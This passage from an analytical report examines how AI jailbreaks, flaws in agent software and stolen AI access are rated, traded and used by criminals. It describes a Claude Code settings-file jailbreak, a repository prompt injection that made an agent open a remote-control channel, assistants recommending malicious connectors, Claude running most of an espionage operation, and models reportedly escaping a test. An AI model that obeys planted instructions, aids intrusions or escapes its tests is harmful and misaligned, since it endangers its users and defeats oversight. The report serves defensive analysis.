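The total sets the minimum level. Assessors can raise it if the formula seems to underestimate the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

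Anthropic shows how a score depends on the date with the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. IT Brief, a technology news site, describes it as a major increase in the jailbreak's value to an attacker. If a model finds Log4Shell today, the gain is zero because every scanner can detect it, so the same finding rates only CJS-0.

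Amazon's jailbreak would also rate CJS-0 based on Anthropic's tests, provided that those tests captured everything the method could do. Anthropic was therefore proposing a scale that would probably give a score of zero to the jailbreak that led the government to restrict its model. That doesn't make the rule wrong, since a method that adds nothing to existing tools is a poor reason to take a model offline. But most of the argument would then be about how to measure capability gain.

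### How spread becomes part of severity

If a tester spends months finding a jailbreak and reports it privately, the jailbreak scores zero for discoverability. If someone then leaks it to a public Telegram channel, discoverability rises to the full score because many more people can use it, even though the model hasn't changed and each use does as much harm as before. The higher score may be enough to move the jailbreak up a level.

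The capability gain from a jailbreak may shrink in the meantime as other models improve. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimated that open-weight models take 5 to 13 months to catch up, which gives a rough idea of how long an advantage might last. A jailbreak that leaks early in that period does more damage than one that leaks near the end. A developer who scores a jailbreak only once will miss both changes.

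Discoverability is also hard to judge because a developer can't see what circulates in private groups, so the score may be too low when a method has spread in secret. It can also be too low for a still-confidential method that is likely to leak, unless the assessors use their power to raise the level.

CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days before Anthropic, and they also include spread. Its "diffusion" criterion separates methods that only one sophisticated team can reproduce from those that less skilled groups share among themselves. It also separates publishing the general technique from publishing the exact prompt, a useful addition because a technique takes more work to use than a finished prompt.

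### The industry's version and its critics

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. All three proposals ask much the same questions:

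| Question | CNAS | Anthropic | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the jailbreak give an attacker? | Unlocks | Capability gain | Capability gain |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Universality | Breadth | Capability scope |
| How easy is it to use? | (none) | Ease of weaponisation | Ease of deployment |
| How easily can others get it? | Diffusion | Discoverability | Ease of discovery |
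| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | Depth | (none) | (none) |

The Forum scores each of its four criteria from zero to three. A jailbreak gets three for capability gain if it makes the model about as useful for cyberattacks as it would be with no safeguards. It gets three for ease of discovery if anyone can look the method up, and zero if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure. Tom's Hardware reports that the capability gain score limits how much the other scores can matter. A zero means developers should deal with the jailbreak through their usual policies, and the Forum stresses that it doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

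Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test this first version on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises against relying on this version before then.

Resilient Cyber criticised Anthropic's draft soon after the company announced it, and much of the criticism also applies to the Forum's version. The article compares Anthropic's draft with CVSS, which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Many organisations used those ratings to decide what to fix first, although a rating doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine matters. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for federal repair deadlines.

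A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way. In the article's example, the same jailbreak could work on a chatbot that answers customers' questions and on an agent that can change a company's live systems. It could get the same score for both, but it would be far more dangerous on the agent. A developer can't know the details of every customer's system, so each customer would have to adjust the score for its own, and the author expects that most won't.

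He also doubts that companies should own the scale used to judge their own models. Techzine raises a similar concern and describes Anthropic as trying to write the rules for the whole industry. The Forum's version involves more companies, but it would still be used to rate their own models. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body do the work, such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. Its author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, so he also has an interest in whose scale the industry adopts.

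## Flaws in AI software and agent plug-ins

The ordinary software around a model stores keys, handles private data and executes the model's output. An attacker who finds a flaw in this software may get the keys and data, and control what it executes, without first needing a jailbreak or a stolen key.

### What the software around a model holds

A shop that wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails might build it with a framework, which joins a model to tools and data. The shop might send the agent's requests through a gateway, a program that holds the shop's keys for several developers' models and passes each request to the right one. If the shop runs an open-weight model itself, it also needs a model server. Connectors give the agent access to the mailbox and the list of orders. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI applications to other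 systems, and are called MCP servers. The shop may also add skills, which are written instructions for particular tasks, sometimes with scripts.

| Software | Example | What an intruder may get |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Langflow, PraisonAI | API keys, database passwords, the ability to set the agent to work |
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Keys for every model the company pays for |
| Model server | LMDeploy | Cloud login details, a view of the company's internal network |
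| Connector | An MCP server for email | Whatever the connector can reach, such as files or messages |

A gateway is an attractive target because it collects many keys in one place. Clark (2026) writes in *CVE-2026-42208* that a single entry in a LiteLLM database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit, along with powerful Anthropic and Amazon credentials. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security vendor. According to comments in SC Media, a gateway also holds prompts and answers, so an intruder could read what a company's staff ask their models.

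PraisonAI, a framework for running several agents together, included an older component with its login check switched off, as Clark (2026) explains in *CVE-2026-44338*. Anyone who could reach the server could start the agents. The server ignored the text of the request and ran the job its owner had set up, so an intruder couldn't give the agents new orders but could start the same job thousands of times at the owner's expense. If the job sent messages or changed files, the agents would do that each time.

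Credentials held by AI software can also give attackers access to systems unrelated to AI models. Sophos (2026) cites the Salesloft/Drift incident, in which attackers used a chatbot's login tokens to compromise customer records in Salesforce.

Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counts 6,086 publicly recorded flaws across AI systems, including 363 in agent software and 102 in MCP servers. Of the MCP server flaws, 95 date from 2025. MCP was new and many people had begun to examine it, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that the servers became less safe. The count also doesn't show how many of the flaws attackers use. Attackers don't always need a flaw, since Bitsight's *The Invisible Expansion of the Attack Surface* reports roughly 1,000 MCP servers on the open internet that let anyone in.

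### Langflow, hour by hour

On 17 March 2026 an advisory appeared on GitHub about Langflow, a popular open-source framework for building agents. An advisory is a public notice that describes a flaw, the versions it affects and what users should do. According to this one, anyone who could reach a vulnerable server could run their own code on it without logging in.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) uses attacks on honeypots to reconstruct the day after the advisory. Honeypots are decoy servers that run the flawed software to record what attackers do, and Sysdig set them up within hours of the advisory's publication.

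| Time (UTC) | Time since the advisory | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March, 20:05 | 0 | GitHub carries the advisory; no exploit code is public |
| 18 March, 16:04 | 19 hours 59 minutes | A scanner tests a decoy for the flaw |
| 18 March, 16:39 | 20 hours 34 minutes | Steady scanning of several decoys begins |
| 18 March, about 17:00 to 20:00 | 21 to 24 hours | Someone with custom scripts looks through files and tries to install more malware |
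| 18 March, 20:55 | 24 hours 50 minutes | An attacker copies a server's settings, which on a real server usually include API keys and passwords |

Attacks on the decoys came from six internet addresses over two days, but probably from far fewer people, perhaps only two. Four of the addresses sent the same test within 35 minutes, and Sysdig thinks a single operator was behind them. The other two sent data to the same server, so one operator may have controlled both.

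The first scans were labelled as coming from nuclei, a scanner that uses a separate template to test for each known flaw. The official collection had no template for this flaw, so Sysdig infers that somebody had written a private one within hours, using only the description in the advisory.

Sysdig's introduction mentions stolen keys that gave access to connected databases, but the attacks Sysdig documents were on its own decoys, so they show what attackers tried to do but not how many real companies lost anything. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit on 25 March, another sign that the danger went beyond the decoys. A company that waited for this listing before acting would have started a week after the first recorded attempt.

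### LMDeploy and LiteLLM: when did the clock start?

Two more incidents followed in April. LMDeploy, a model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can run models that process images. Its flaw let an outsider make the server fetch addresses inside a company's private network. A flaw in LiteLLM's key check let an attacker query the gateway's database without a valid key.

The press reported that the first attack on LMDeploy came about half a day after public disclosure. The Hacker News (2026), for example, reports attacks less than 13 hours after that disclosure, but also reports that the project had published its advisory the week before. Both statements can be true because an advisory on GitHub may be published twice. The project first posts it on its own page, where only people who watch that project are likely to see it. GitHub later adds it to a central database, which security tools use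 to alert their users.

| | LMDeploy | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory on the project's own page | 18 April, 15:09 | 20 April, 21:14 |
| Advisory in GitHub's central database | 21 April, 15:04 | 24 April, 16:17 |
| First attack attempt that Sysdig saw | 22 April, 03:35 | 26 April, 04:24 |
| Time from the database entry | 12 hours 31 minutes | 36 hours 7 minutes |
| Time from the project's own advisory | 84 hours 26 minutes | 127 hours 10 minutes |

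Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) measures the time to attack from the database entry for the LMDeploy flaw, and Clark does the same for LiteLLM. This reasonably measures how long most defenders had, since few of them follow every project's page. But an attacker who does follow those pages can start three or four days earlier, so the shorter figures are poor evidence of how quickly anyone can turn an advisory into an attack.

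Nobody can say whether attackers used that head start against LMDeploy. Sysdig set up its decoy only after the advisory had reached the central database, so it would have missed any attack in the previous three days.

The attack Sysdig recorded lasted eight minutes and came from one address. The attacker asked the server for the login details of its cloud account, then used the server to find out which databases and other internal services would respond. The attacker also tried a control that can cut the connection between parts of a model server. Sysdig knew of no public exploit code at the time.

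The LiteLLM attacker went straight for the three database tables that hold the most valuable secrets: the gateway's own keys, the keys for outside models and the program's settings. The attacker made 17 attempts in 21 minutes. After a pause, similar requests came from a neighbouring address, ending with a crude attempt to get any data. Clark takes this as a sign that an automated tool had reached the end of its list. He didn't see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, and he doesn't say whether the target was a decoy.

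Clark also warns that companies whose alerts depend on CVE numbers, the standard labels for known flaws, would have learned of this one too late. OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), an entry in a public database of such flaws, lists the publication date as 8 May, twelve days after the first attempt.

These times are closer to the start of exposure. None of them measures how long defenders have, because one attempt on one server is not wide use.

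### The advisory as the source of the method

None of Sysdig's accounts mentions a criminal who sold the exploit. For Langflow and LMDeploy, Sysdig concludes that attackers built their exploits from the advisories. Clark thinks the LiteLLM attacker needed only the advisory and the program's public source code, because the attacker knew the names of the database tables. An attacker also built an exploit from the advisory for marimo, a program for writing and running Python code. Sysdig saw the first attempt 9 hours and 41 minutes after that advisory, and the attacker stole credentials in under three minutes.

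The LMDeploy advisory named the faulty file and function, described the missing check and, according to Sysdig, included a sample of the vulnerable code. Companies need to know which feature is affected to decide whether to switch it off, but most do not need the code. Leaving out the code might have given defenders more time, though probably not much, because LMDeploy is open source and anyone can compare the repaired version with the old one to see what the developers changed.

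Sysdig argues that an attacker can use an advisory this detailed as a ready-made prompt to get an exploit from a language model. This is plausible, but Sysdig has no direct evidence that the LMDeploy attacker did it. For LiteLLM, Clark leaves open whether the attacker read the source code unaided or with a model's help.

This fits a wider pattern in cybercrime. Drawing on earlier research, Hughes and colleagues write that new kinds of flaws and exploits rarely if ever come from the underground. They come mostly from academics, security companies and governments, and criminals are better at finding ways to use them.

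Sellers may still play a part, since Sysdig could not tell whether whoever wrote the private Langflow template ran the scans or passed the template on to others. In May, a scanner tested for the PraisonAI flaw 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory. It sent about 70 requests in 50 seconds on each of two passes and looked for several kinds of agent software, so somebody seems to maintain a tool and quickly add checks for new flaws. Clark's title calls this exploitation, but the scanner only confirmed that the login check was missing and never started an agent. Clark also notes that the newest release on PyPI, the usual download site for Python software, was still vulnerable at publication, so installing the latest version would not have helped.

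The trade is easier to see after a break-in, when attackers have access to sell. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes an operation that Pillar Security researchers followed in December 2025 and January 2026. A scanner looked for model servers and chatbots left open to the internet, and other machines tested what it found. A marketplace called silver.inc, which advertised on Discord and Telegram, then resold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Pillar's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, or 972 a day. The attackers relied mostly on careless settings, so they didn't need a security advisory to point them to a software flaw.

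A separate group was looking for open MCP servers, and by the end of January its scans made up 60% of the traffic. Techzine reports that an intruder can use such a server to reach a company's files and databases, which may be worth more than free use of a model.

These incidents are good evidence that an attacker can be ready within a day of a detailed advisory, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the average flaw is attacked. Sysdig writes about flaws that attackers went for quickly, and doesn't report in its articles how many other flaws its decoys recorded no attacks on. It also sells the kind of software it recommends as the main defence against attacks that come within hours, which detects an intruder's behaviour. However, a decoy records only the attackers who happen to find it, so the first attack on a real server may have come earlier.

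### FakeGit and the fake connectors

Attackers can also write the dangerous software themselves and wait for people to install it. In July 2026 the browser company Island described one such campaign, FakeGit. Its *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports about 7,600 malicious repositories, or project pages, on GitHub, created by some 6,600 profiles. About 1,400 were related to AI tools, and more than 800 of these posed as skills or MCP servers. The attackers had targeted software developers for years before they turned to AI. They created the most AI-related repositories in April, nearly 300.

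A typical fake copies the name and description of a real project and includes instructions to download a ZIP file and run the program inside. One imitated a well-known collection of Claude skills. The original had more than 67,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, and the copy had 63. Another fake came from a profile whose name differed by one character from an established developer's.

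Island opened one of these files, which was advertised as a connector with 263 tools for Databricks, a data service. It instead contained only a launcher, a program for running scripts and a hidden script. The script is SmartLoader, malware that installs other malware. Analysis of similar samples shows that it then installs StealC, an infostealer. FakeGit can therefore supply the market for stolen accounts, although Island doesn't trace any stolen account to a sale.

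Island also found more than 600 listings for the fakes beyond GitHub, in public registries where people look for skills and connectors. It could not tell whether the registries had copied the entries from GitHub automatically or somebody had submitted them. Some registries reproduced the attackers' whole page, including the download link. A listing may make a fake look as if someone has checked it, even if a program added it without review.

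Island counted more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. The real number of downloads is higher, because thousands of other repositories kept the ZIP file where GitHub publishes no download count. But downloads are a poor measure of how many people FakeGit infected, since one person or program can download a file many times, and many who download it may never run it. The figure also covers the whole campaign, and Island gives no separate total for the fake skills and connectors.

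AI assistants sometimes suggested the fakes. Island asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to find a free skill for writing film-style prompts. In one run it favored a harmless project but also offered a malicious one, and it repeated the instruction to click past a security warning. In other runs it detected the suspicious contents and refused to recommend them. Gemini and ChatGPT put a fake Walmart connector first in their suggestions.

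Island calls this AgentBaiting. Its examples show that it can happen, but not how often, because Island reports only a few requests and no failure rate. The requests also matched fakes that Island already knew about. In these examples the assistants didn't run the malware, and a human reader could have seen the attackers' instructions. The assistants made much the same mistake as a search engine that ranks a fraudulent site too high.

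Bitsight saw members of criminal forums discussing how the FakeGit campaign worked, according to Help Net Security. Bitsight's study ran until August, so some members may have learned about the campaign from Island's public report, much as other attackers learn about flaws from advisories.

### Is anyone selling prompt injection?

Agents that read emails, web pages and other people's code are vulnerable to prompt injection. Criminals know about it, but there is little evidence that they buy and sell such attacks.

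Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67% on the 16 underground forums covered by the Bitsight study that found MONST3R-AI, Help Net Security reports. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions reach the model through something it reads, such as a web page. Bitsight counted the three subjects together, so the whole rise could have come from talk about agents and MCP. All AI discussion on these forums also grew, by 45%, so mentions of the three subjects rose by only about 15% relative to all AI discussion (1.67 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.15). Talk of jailbreaks grew faster, by roughly three quarters, and was still the largest topic.

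A mention of an attack also doesn't show that anyone is selling it. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* describes people experimenting with prompt injection, which is still some way from selling a product. To show what prompt injection can do to a programming agent, Stevens cites a demonstration by researchers at 0DIN, who used an ordinary-looking repository to get Claude Code to open a connection through which an outsider could control the developer's computer. The researchers published this as a warning, and Stevens doesn't report that anyone offered it for sale.

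The nearest thing to a packaged product is a jailbreak for Claude Code that Check Point Research found on forums. Claude Code reads a settings file in each project for instructions on how to behave there, and the package supplies a file instructing it to ignore its safeguards. The poster claims, with screenshots, that Claude Code then wrote malware for controlling someone else's computer, but Check Point doesn't report testing this. The user adds the file himself to make the agent misbehave, so Check Point says this isn't prompt injection in the traditional sense. It would become prompt injection if an attacker hid such a file in a project that somebody else was going to open, so a seller could offer the same file for either purpose.

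Prompt injection is probably harder to sell than a jailbreak, which a buyer can easily test. Someone who buys a prompt injection has to get it in front of another person's agent, and that agent has to obey it and have access to something worth stealing. The buyer may not know which model the agent uses or what its owner has told it to ignore. The Gray Swan contest showed in 2025 that reusable attacks exist, so a seller could have something to offer. But FakeGit's operators used a copied project page and a ZIP file to reach people who use agents, without needing prompt injection.

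## How large the trade is and how much it helps criminals

There is no reliable public total for what criminals spend on jailbreaks, criminal chatbots and stolen access. Most attempts to measure the trade count forum posts, which researchers can collect in large numbers. It is harder to count customers, and hardest to count successful attacks.

### What customer numbers show

A few sellers have exposed their customer numbers by mistake. Poison Claude had 881 users, according to The Hacker News, and listed 872 of them as active. Since that is nearly all of them, "active" may mean only that an account was open. Ecomagent.in, a similar reseller in a legal grey area, had an estimated 970 users.

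The leaked source code of one service called WormGPT came with a count of about 200 people who had paid. Skulkin puts an ordinary subscription at $20 to $50 a month, so 200 customers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month, or less if they did not all subscribe at once. That could support one seller, but it is less than the $25,000 that the software architect's stolen access cost him.

These services may not be typical, because researchers know their numbers only through leaks and mistakes. Rapid7 describes the market as far less mature and stable than the legal software business whose subscriptions and support channels it copies. Even a complete sales figure would miss everyone who uses a free jailbreak or downloads an uncensored model.

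### How the Cambridge study worked

Hughes, Collier and Thomas at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre conducted the largest academic study of how cybercriminals talk about AI. The Centre's archive, CrimeBB, holds more than 100 million posts made over more than 15 years on general hacking forums and on specialist forums for subjects such as game cheating, romance scams and search engine fraud.

Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept the whole thread if any post in it matched. After removing threads from before November 2022, they had 97,895, the latest from 10 December 2025. Not all of these are about AI, since people also write about phone models and prompt delivery, so the total is better treated as a collection to search than as a measure of criminal interest.

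There were too many forum threads to read, so the researchers used a topic model, a program that groups texts with similar meanings. It found 122 topics with at least ten threads each, and 11 of these concerned AI. None of the 11 ever had more than 100 new threads in a month. To check the model, the researchers looked at six forum boards devoted to AI and found that it had not assigned 43.7% of the threads there to any topic. Its monthly counts therefore leave out a good deal of AI discussion. New subjects are the most likely to be missed, because a subject needs at least ten threads to count as a topic.

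The main findings come from reading. Two researchers studied 3,203 threads chosen in three ways:

- 300 at random, spread across forums and dates
- 300 at random, spread across the topics
- 2,603 that a small language model had labelled as related to "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program in plain words and lets an AI write it

About a fifth of the threads the language model selected had nothing to do with AI, and it almost always put the rest in the wrong category. The selected threads were long and interesting, but on their own they would have made vibe coding look far more common than it was. The random samples corrected this, and one of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

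### What forum members did with AI

Chatbots marketed for crime drew a lot of discussion but few reports of success. People asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime in general terms. Many reviewers found the chatbots of little use. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack with them or used them to build working tools. People who claimed to have developed one such product said it was just an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-J, and that a jailbroken ChatGPT could do as well or better.

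Discussion of these products declined from early 2024, and jailbreaks of mainstream models largely replaced them. Members grew frustrated with jailbreaks too once methods began to fail within days or a week. Many found the Chinese model DeepSeek less restricted than its American rivals. ReliaQuest saw the same move away from dedicated criminal models. A smaller academic study of 160 threads, which Hughes and colleagues cite, also found many attempts to use mainstream AI and little successful use of criminal versions.

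AI did help people who could already program. They used it to write routine code and find errors, often in legal jobs or hobby projects, and said a user had to know enough to notice its mistakes. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software flaw or significantly improve malware.

The most common criminal uses involved little hacking. Criminals filled websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, ran social media bots, and used generated text, pictures and voices in romance scams. Many of these schemes earned at most a few hundred dollars a week but took hours of manual work. They also became less profitable as more people tried them. Some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to legal chatbots.

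Image abuse is a more serious exception. In 2023 one seller offered fake nude pictures of any woman for $1 each, or 50 for $40. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices as a rough measure of how well safeguards work, because a service that is hard to provide should cost more. But prices also fall when sellers compete or when a better open-weight image model appears, so a price change would be hard to interpret.

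### How much of this is due to safeguards?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make misuse harder even when people can get round them. A jailbreak that fails every few days may still satisfy a curious individual, but it is a poor basis for a business that needs to run automatically for months.

Their study also suggests another reason AI has changed so little. Most cybercriminals already rely on scripts that other people wrote, and their harder problems are finding customers, avoiding bans and moving money. If programming skill was never the main obstacle, a chatbot that writes code would not help much even without safeguards.

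BI.ZONE, where Skulkin works, tested chatbots without effective safeguards. According to its *Dark AI* (2026), none of the most popular uncensored models could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts had a sound structure, but essential parts were broken. These models didn't refuse to help, so they were limited by their ability. Safeguards matter most for stronger closed models, which could do more harm if they complied. The forum evidence is therefore consistent with safeguards being useful, but it doesn't let us separate their effect from that of weak models and unskilled users.

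### Claude becomes an ordinary tool

The researchers later extended their sample to 10 July 2026, which brought it to 175,290 threads. The sample grew by 77,395 threads in seven months, or about 11,000 a month, compared with roughly 2,600 a month before. The researchers don't break down the increase, some of which may come from older threads in which somebody has since mentioned AI.

From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Claude for coding, at about the same time as legitimate programmers did. They mostly used it for the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, such as a website. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished a project with AI's help but found that nobody would pay for it. Freelance programmers on the forums reported falling prices.

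The evidence for this part of the study is weaker. The researchers read 575 threads from the extended sample, 548 of which a language model had selected for their relevance to vibe coding. They had already warned that such a selection exaggerates how common vibe coding is. However, a separate count of product names also shows mentions of Claude rising rapidly in early 2026, so the change is probably real even if its size is uncertain.

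Jailbreaks remained a major subject but became more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that developers' countermeasures were working. Members also asked for and advertised skills for AI agents. Fraud against other members increased, often by sellers who took money for Claude access they didn't have, so an advert for access is weak evidence that any was sold.

### What the security companies counted

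Security companies have published several other counts, ranging from thousands of posts to tens of millions. Flashpoint's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats* reports over 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for crime in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint's *AI and Threat Intelligence* reports 2.6 million AI-related posts in five months. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) covers about 7,400 posts.

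| Source | What the researchers counted | Where they looked | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 97,895 threads that matched an AI-related word, later 175,290 | Forums open to anyone | November 2022 to December 2025, later to July 2026 |
| Bitsight, reported by Help Net Security | Percentage changes in mentions of particular subjects | 16 underground forums | February to August 2026 |
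| BI.ZONE | More than 7,400 posts that refer to AI models and tools | Forums and Telegram channels | Not stated |
| Flashpoint | Over 22 million posts about AI and crime | Forums, chat channels and public sites | January to June 2026 |
| Flashpoint | Over 2.6 million AI-related posts | More than 100,000 sources | Five months, not named |

Flashpoint's two totals work out at about 3.7 million and 0.5 million posts a month, a sevenfold difference that the company doesn't explain. Talk of AI may have grown between the two periods, or Flashpoint may have changed what it counts. Flashpoint does mention heavy spamming on Telegram and similar platforms, where a seller can post the same advert hundreds of times.

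The 22 million posts are thus poor evidence for Flashpoint's much stronger claim that custom criminal models let unsophisticated attackers work very quickly. Flashpoint describes no test of those models. BI.ZONE tested some and concluded that they can help experienced attackers with routine work but can't make up for a beginner's lack of knowledge.

Of the posts BI.ZONE studied, more than 77% were about getting round the restrictions of public models, 22% were about uncensored models, and only about 1% were about using AI throughout an attack. Discussion surged in December 2025 and January 2026, after several companies had released new models. The surge could have come from people testing the new models, whether or not they got past the safeguards.

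BI.ZONE found that about 30% of the uncensored products it examined were public models with bypass prompts already installed, and the rest were altered open-source models. But Ciancaglini and Sancho found that services built on jailbroken commercial models dominated the market in 2025. Both findings may be right, since BI.ZONE included free models, which are often open-source, while Ciancaglini and Sancho focused on paid, branded services.

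BI.ZONE also writes that AI-assisted targeted attacks rose by 93% in 2025 and tripled in early 2026. It does not give the number of attacks or say how it recognised AI assistance. BI.ZONE sells AI-based defences, so readers have more reason to trust its disappointing test results than this alarming trend.

### Why more posts need not mean more attacks

Bitsight found that talk of jailbreaks rose by about three quarters and mentions of vibe coding more than doubled, while mentions of criminal chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT fell by 8.7%. Help Net Security's account of these findings gives percentages but not the number of posts, so a large increase could have started from very few.

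An invented example shows how such an increase can hide a decline:

| | February | August |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts, including repeats | 300 | 900 |
| Questions, complaints and news | 500 | 700 |
| Posts that contain a jailbreak method | 200 | 150 |
| **All posts that mention jailbreaks** | **1,000** | **1,750** |
| Share of the methods that work | 40% | 20% |
| **Working methods** | **80** | **30** |

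In this example, mentions rise by 75% while the number of working methods falls by more than half. Better safeguards cause some of the extra posts, because people whose jailbreak has failed complain and ask for another. Old posts also make mentions harder to interpret. Stevens found somebody still advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023, and describes much of the early jailbreak talk as unverified and often useless.

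Even the 30 working methods are not attacks in themselves, because some people will use them only to make a chatbot swear, and a criminal who uses one to get malware still has to find a victim and get the program to run.

Ransomware is a useful comparison because evidence of attacks also appears outside the forums. Gangs lock a victim's files and often name the victim on a public "leak site" to force payment. Cybersecurity Dive, citing Bitsight, reports that these claims rose by nearly a fifth in 2025, to 6,883. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the forums that Bitsight followed in 2026. The periods don't overlap, so we can't conclude that attacks rose while talk fell. But Help Net Security attributes part of the fall to police takedowns and to people moving to closed channels, both of which could reduce mentions without a drop in attacks.

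Some companies treat criminals' talk about AI as evidence of harm. Bitsight's *The Underground Shift* reports that criminals are talking more about AI and how to jailbreak it, and concludes that this means faster exploits and less time between discovery and break-in. The amount of talk doesn't show that exploits are getting faster, though the attacks on Langflow and LMDeploy suggest they may well be.

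### Who doesn't post

Counts of posts can also be too low. Suppose that each of the 50 members of an open forum breaks into one company a month with AI's help and posts about it. If ten of them move to a private chat and start breaking into ten companies a month each, the number of members posting on the forum falls from 50 to 40, while monthly break-ins rise from 50 to 140.

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join and acknowledge that closed groups and more serious criminals may behave differently. IT Brew reports that much of the jailbreak trade also takes place on Discord and Telegram. Sophos suspects that some criminals are testing the limits of AI without discussing it on forums.

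The researchers argue that anyone with a working method would advertise it. This is convincing about people who make their living selling to other criminals, but less so about those who earn money from the attacks themselves, because a ransomware gang with a better method has little to gain from explaining it to competitors.

Open-weight models give attackers another reason to avoid the forums. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports an analyst's view that criminals can use GLM-5.2 to build their own versions of the tools they once bought. Flashpoint makes a similar point about models that run on private machines. If they are right, a decline in forum trade could mean that more people no longer need sellers.

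Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of exposure had held attackers back. Criminals who use a hosted model may reveal their targets and methods to its developer, a risk they avoid by running a model on their own machines. The argument is plausible but difficult to check, because the same privacy prevents researchers from seeing any increase in attacks.

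### Confirmed misuse

Evidence from real operations shows that some serious criminals use AI. In October 2026, SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware gangs, INC and The Gentlemen. Affiliates carry out attacks with a gang's software for a share of the ransom. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held AI chats alongside stolen credentials and 46 builds of file-locking software. The chats are much better evidence of use than a forum post, since nobody wrote them to impress a buyer. But the number of messages doesn't show how much the answers helped, and a long conversation may mean the model kept getting something wrong.

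AI developers can see how people use their models. Google's threat intelligence group reports that attackers use AI to research targets and build rapport with them before a phishing attempt. It also found malware, HONESTCUE, that requests code from Gemini while running. Google describes this malware as experimental and writes that attackers are only beginning to show interest in building agents.

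Other malware of this kind has drawn press attention out of proportion to its effect on victims. Ciancaglini and Sancho list five examples. One, LameHug, did reach Ukrainian government agencies, and Ukraine's cyber emergency team attributed it with moderate confidence to a Russian state group. Another, PROMPTLOCK, was a demonstration built by researchers at New York University, though it was first announced as AI-written ransomware. A third was unfinished, with some of its functions switched off.

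The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* reports that a Chinese-backed group had Claude carry out 80% to 90% of each operation, with people intervening at only four to six decision points. If human labour had been the only limit, the same staff could have attempted five to ten times as many intrusions as they could without Claude. These figures measure the effort saved, not how often the intrusions succeeded. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that suggests a high failure rate, and note that Claude mostly coordinated widely available open-source tools.

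Ciancaglini and Sancho warn against drawing conclusions about ordinary crime from this campaign, because state-backed groups have more money, more skill and particular targets. The developers' 2026 reports include less sophisticated operations, such as the hacktivist whom Anthropic found using stolen keys and the fake dating agency that OpenAI described. The dating agency fits what the Cambridge researchers saw on the forums, where AI was most useful for producing messages in bulk.

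Some supposed examples of criminal AI use are weak evidence of it. Stevens lists an incident at Hugging Face among real operations that used AI, but it appears to be the same incident that Hughes and colleagues cite as a case of OpenAI's models escaping from a test. Sophos reports a forum administrator's post about an attacker who used Claude against Mexican government networks. The post shows that forum members were discussing the attack, but it isn't independent evidence of how much Claude contributed.

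Hughes and colleagues found no evidence up to mid-2026 of a major disruption in the hacking side of cybercrime, and their advice is "don't panic". The confirmed cases don't contradict this finding, but the advice shouldn't reassure a company that skilled attackers have reason to target. The attackers in those cases used AI to do more of what they already knew how to do, and a search of open forums would have missed most of their work. Lawfare similarly says that open-weight models speed up experts' work but can't run a whole campaign on request.

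Researchers can't tell from developers' reports how common such attacks are either. A developer describes only the cases it has noticed and chosen to publish, and it can't see what people do with a rival's model or a model they run on their own machines. As more attackers switch to open-weight models, researchers will depend more on accidents like the exposure of the seven servers.

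## Why the spread of a method shortens the defender's time

Finding a jailbreak or a software flaw can take days of skilled work, but copying the method of attack often takes minutes. Once a method begins to circulate, the difficulty of finding it no longer limits how many people can use it. The defender still has to understand the method, build a defence and put it in place.

### The cases side by side

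| Method | Who found it | How it spread | Time to a product or first attack | Time to a fix | Was a fix possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts of 2023 | Mostly amateurs | Free posts on Reddit and Discord, then prompt websites | Not measured | Most worked in June 2023 and failed in November | Partly, since rewording revived some |
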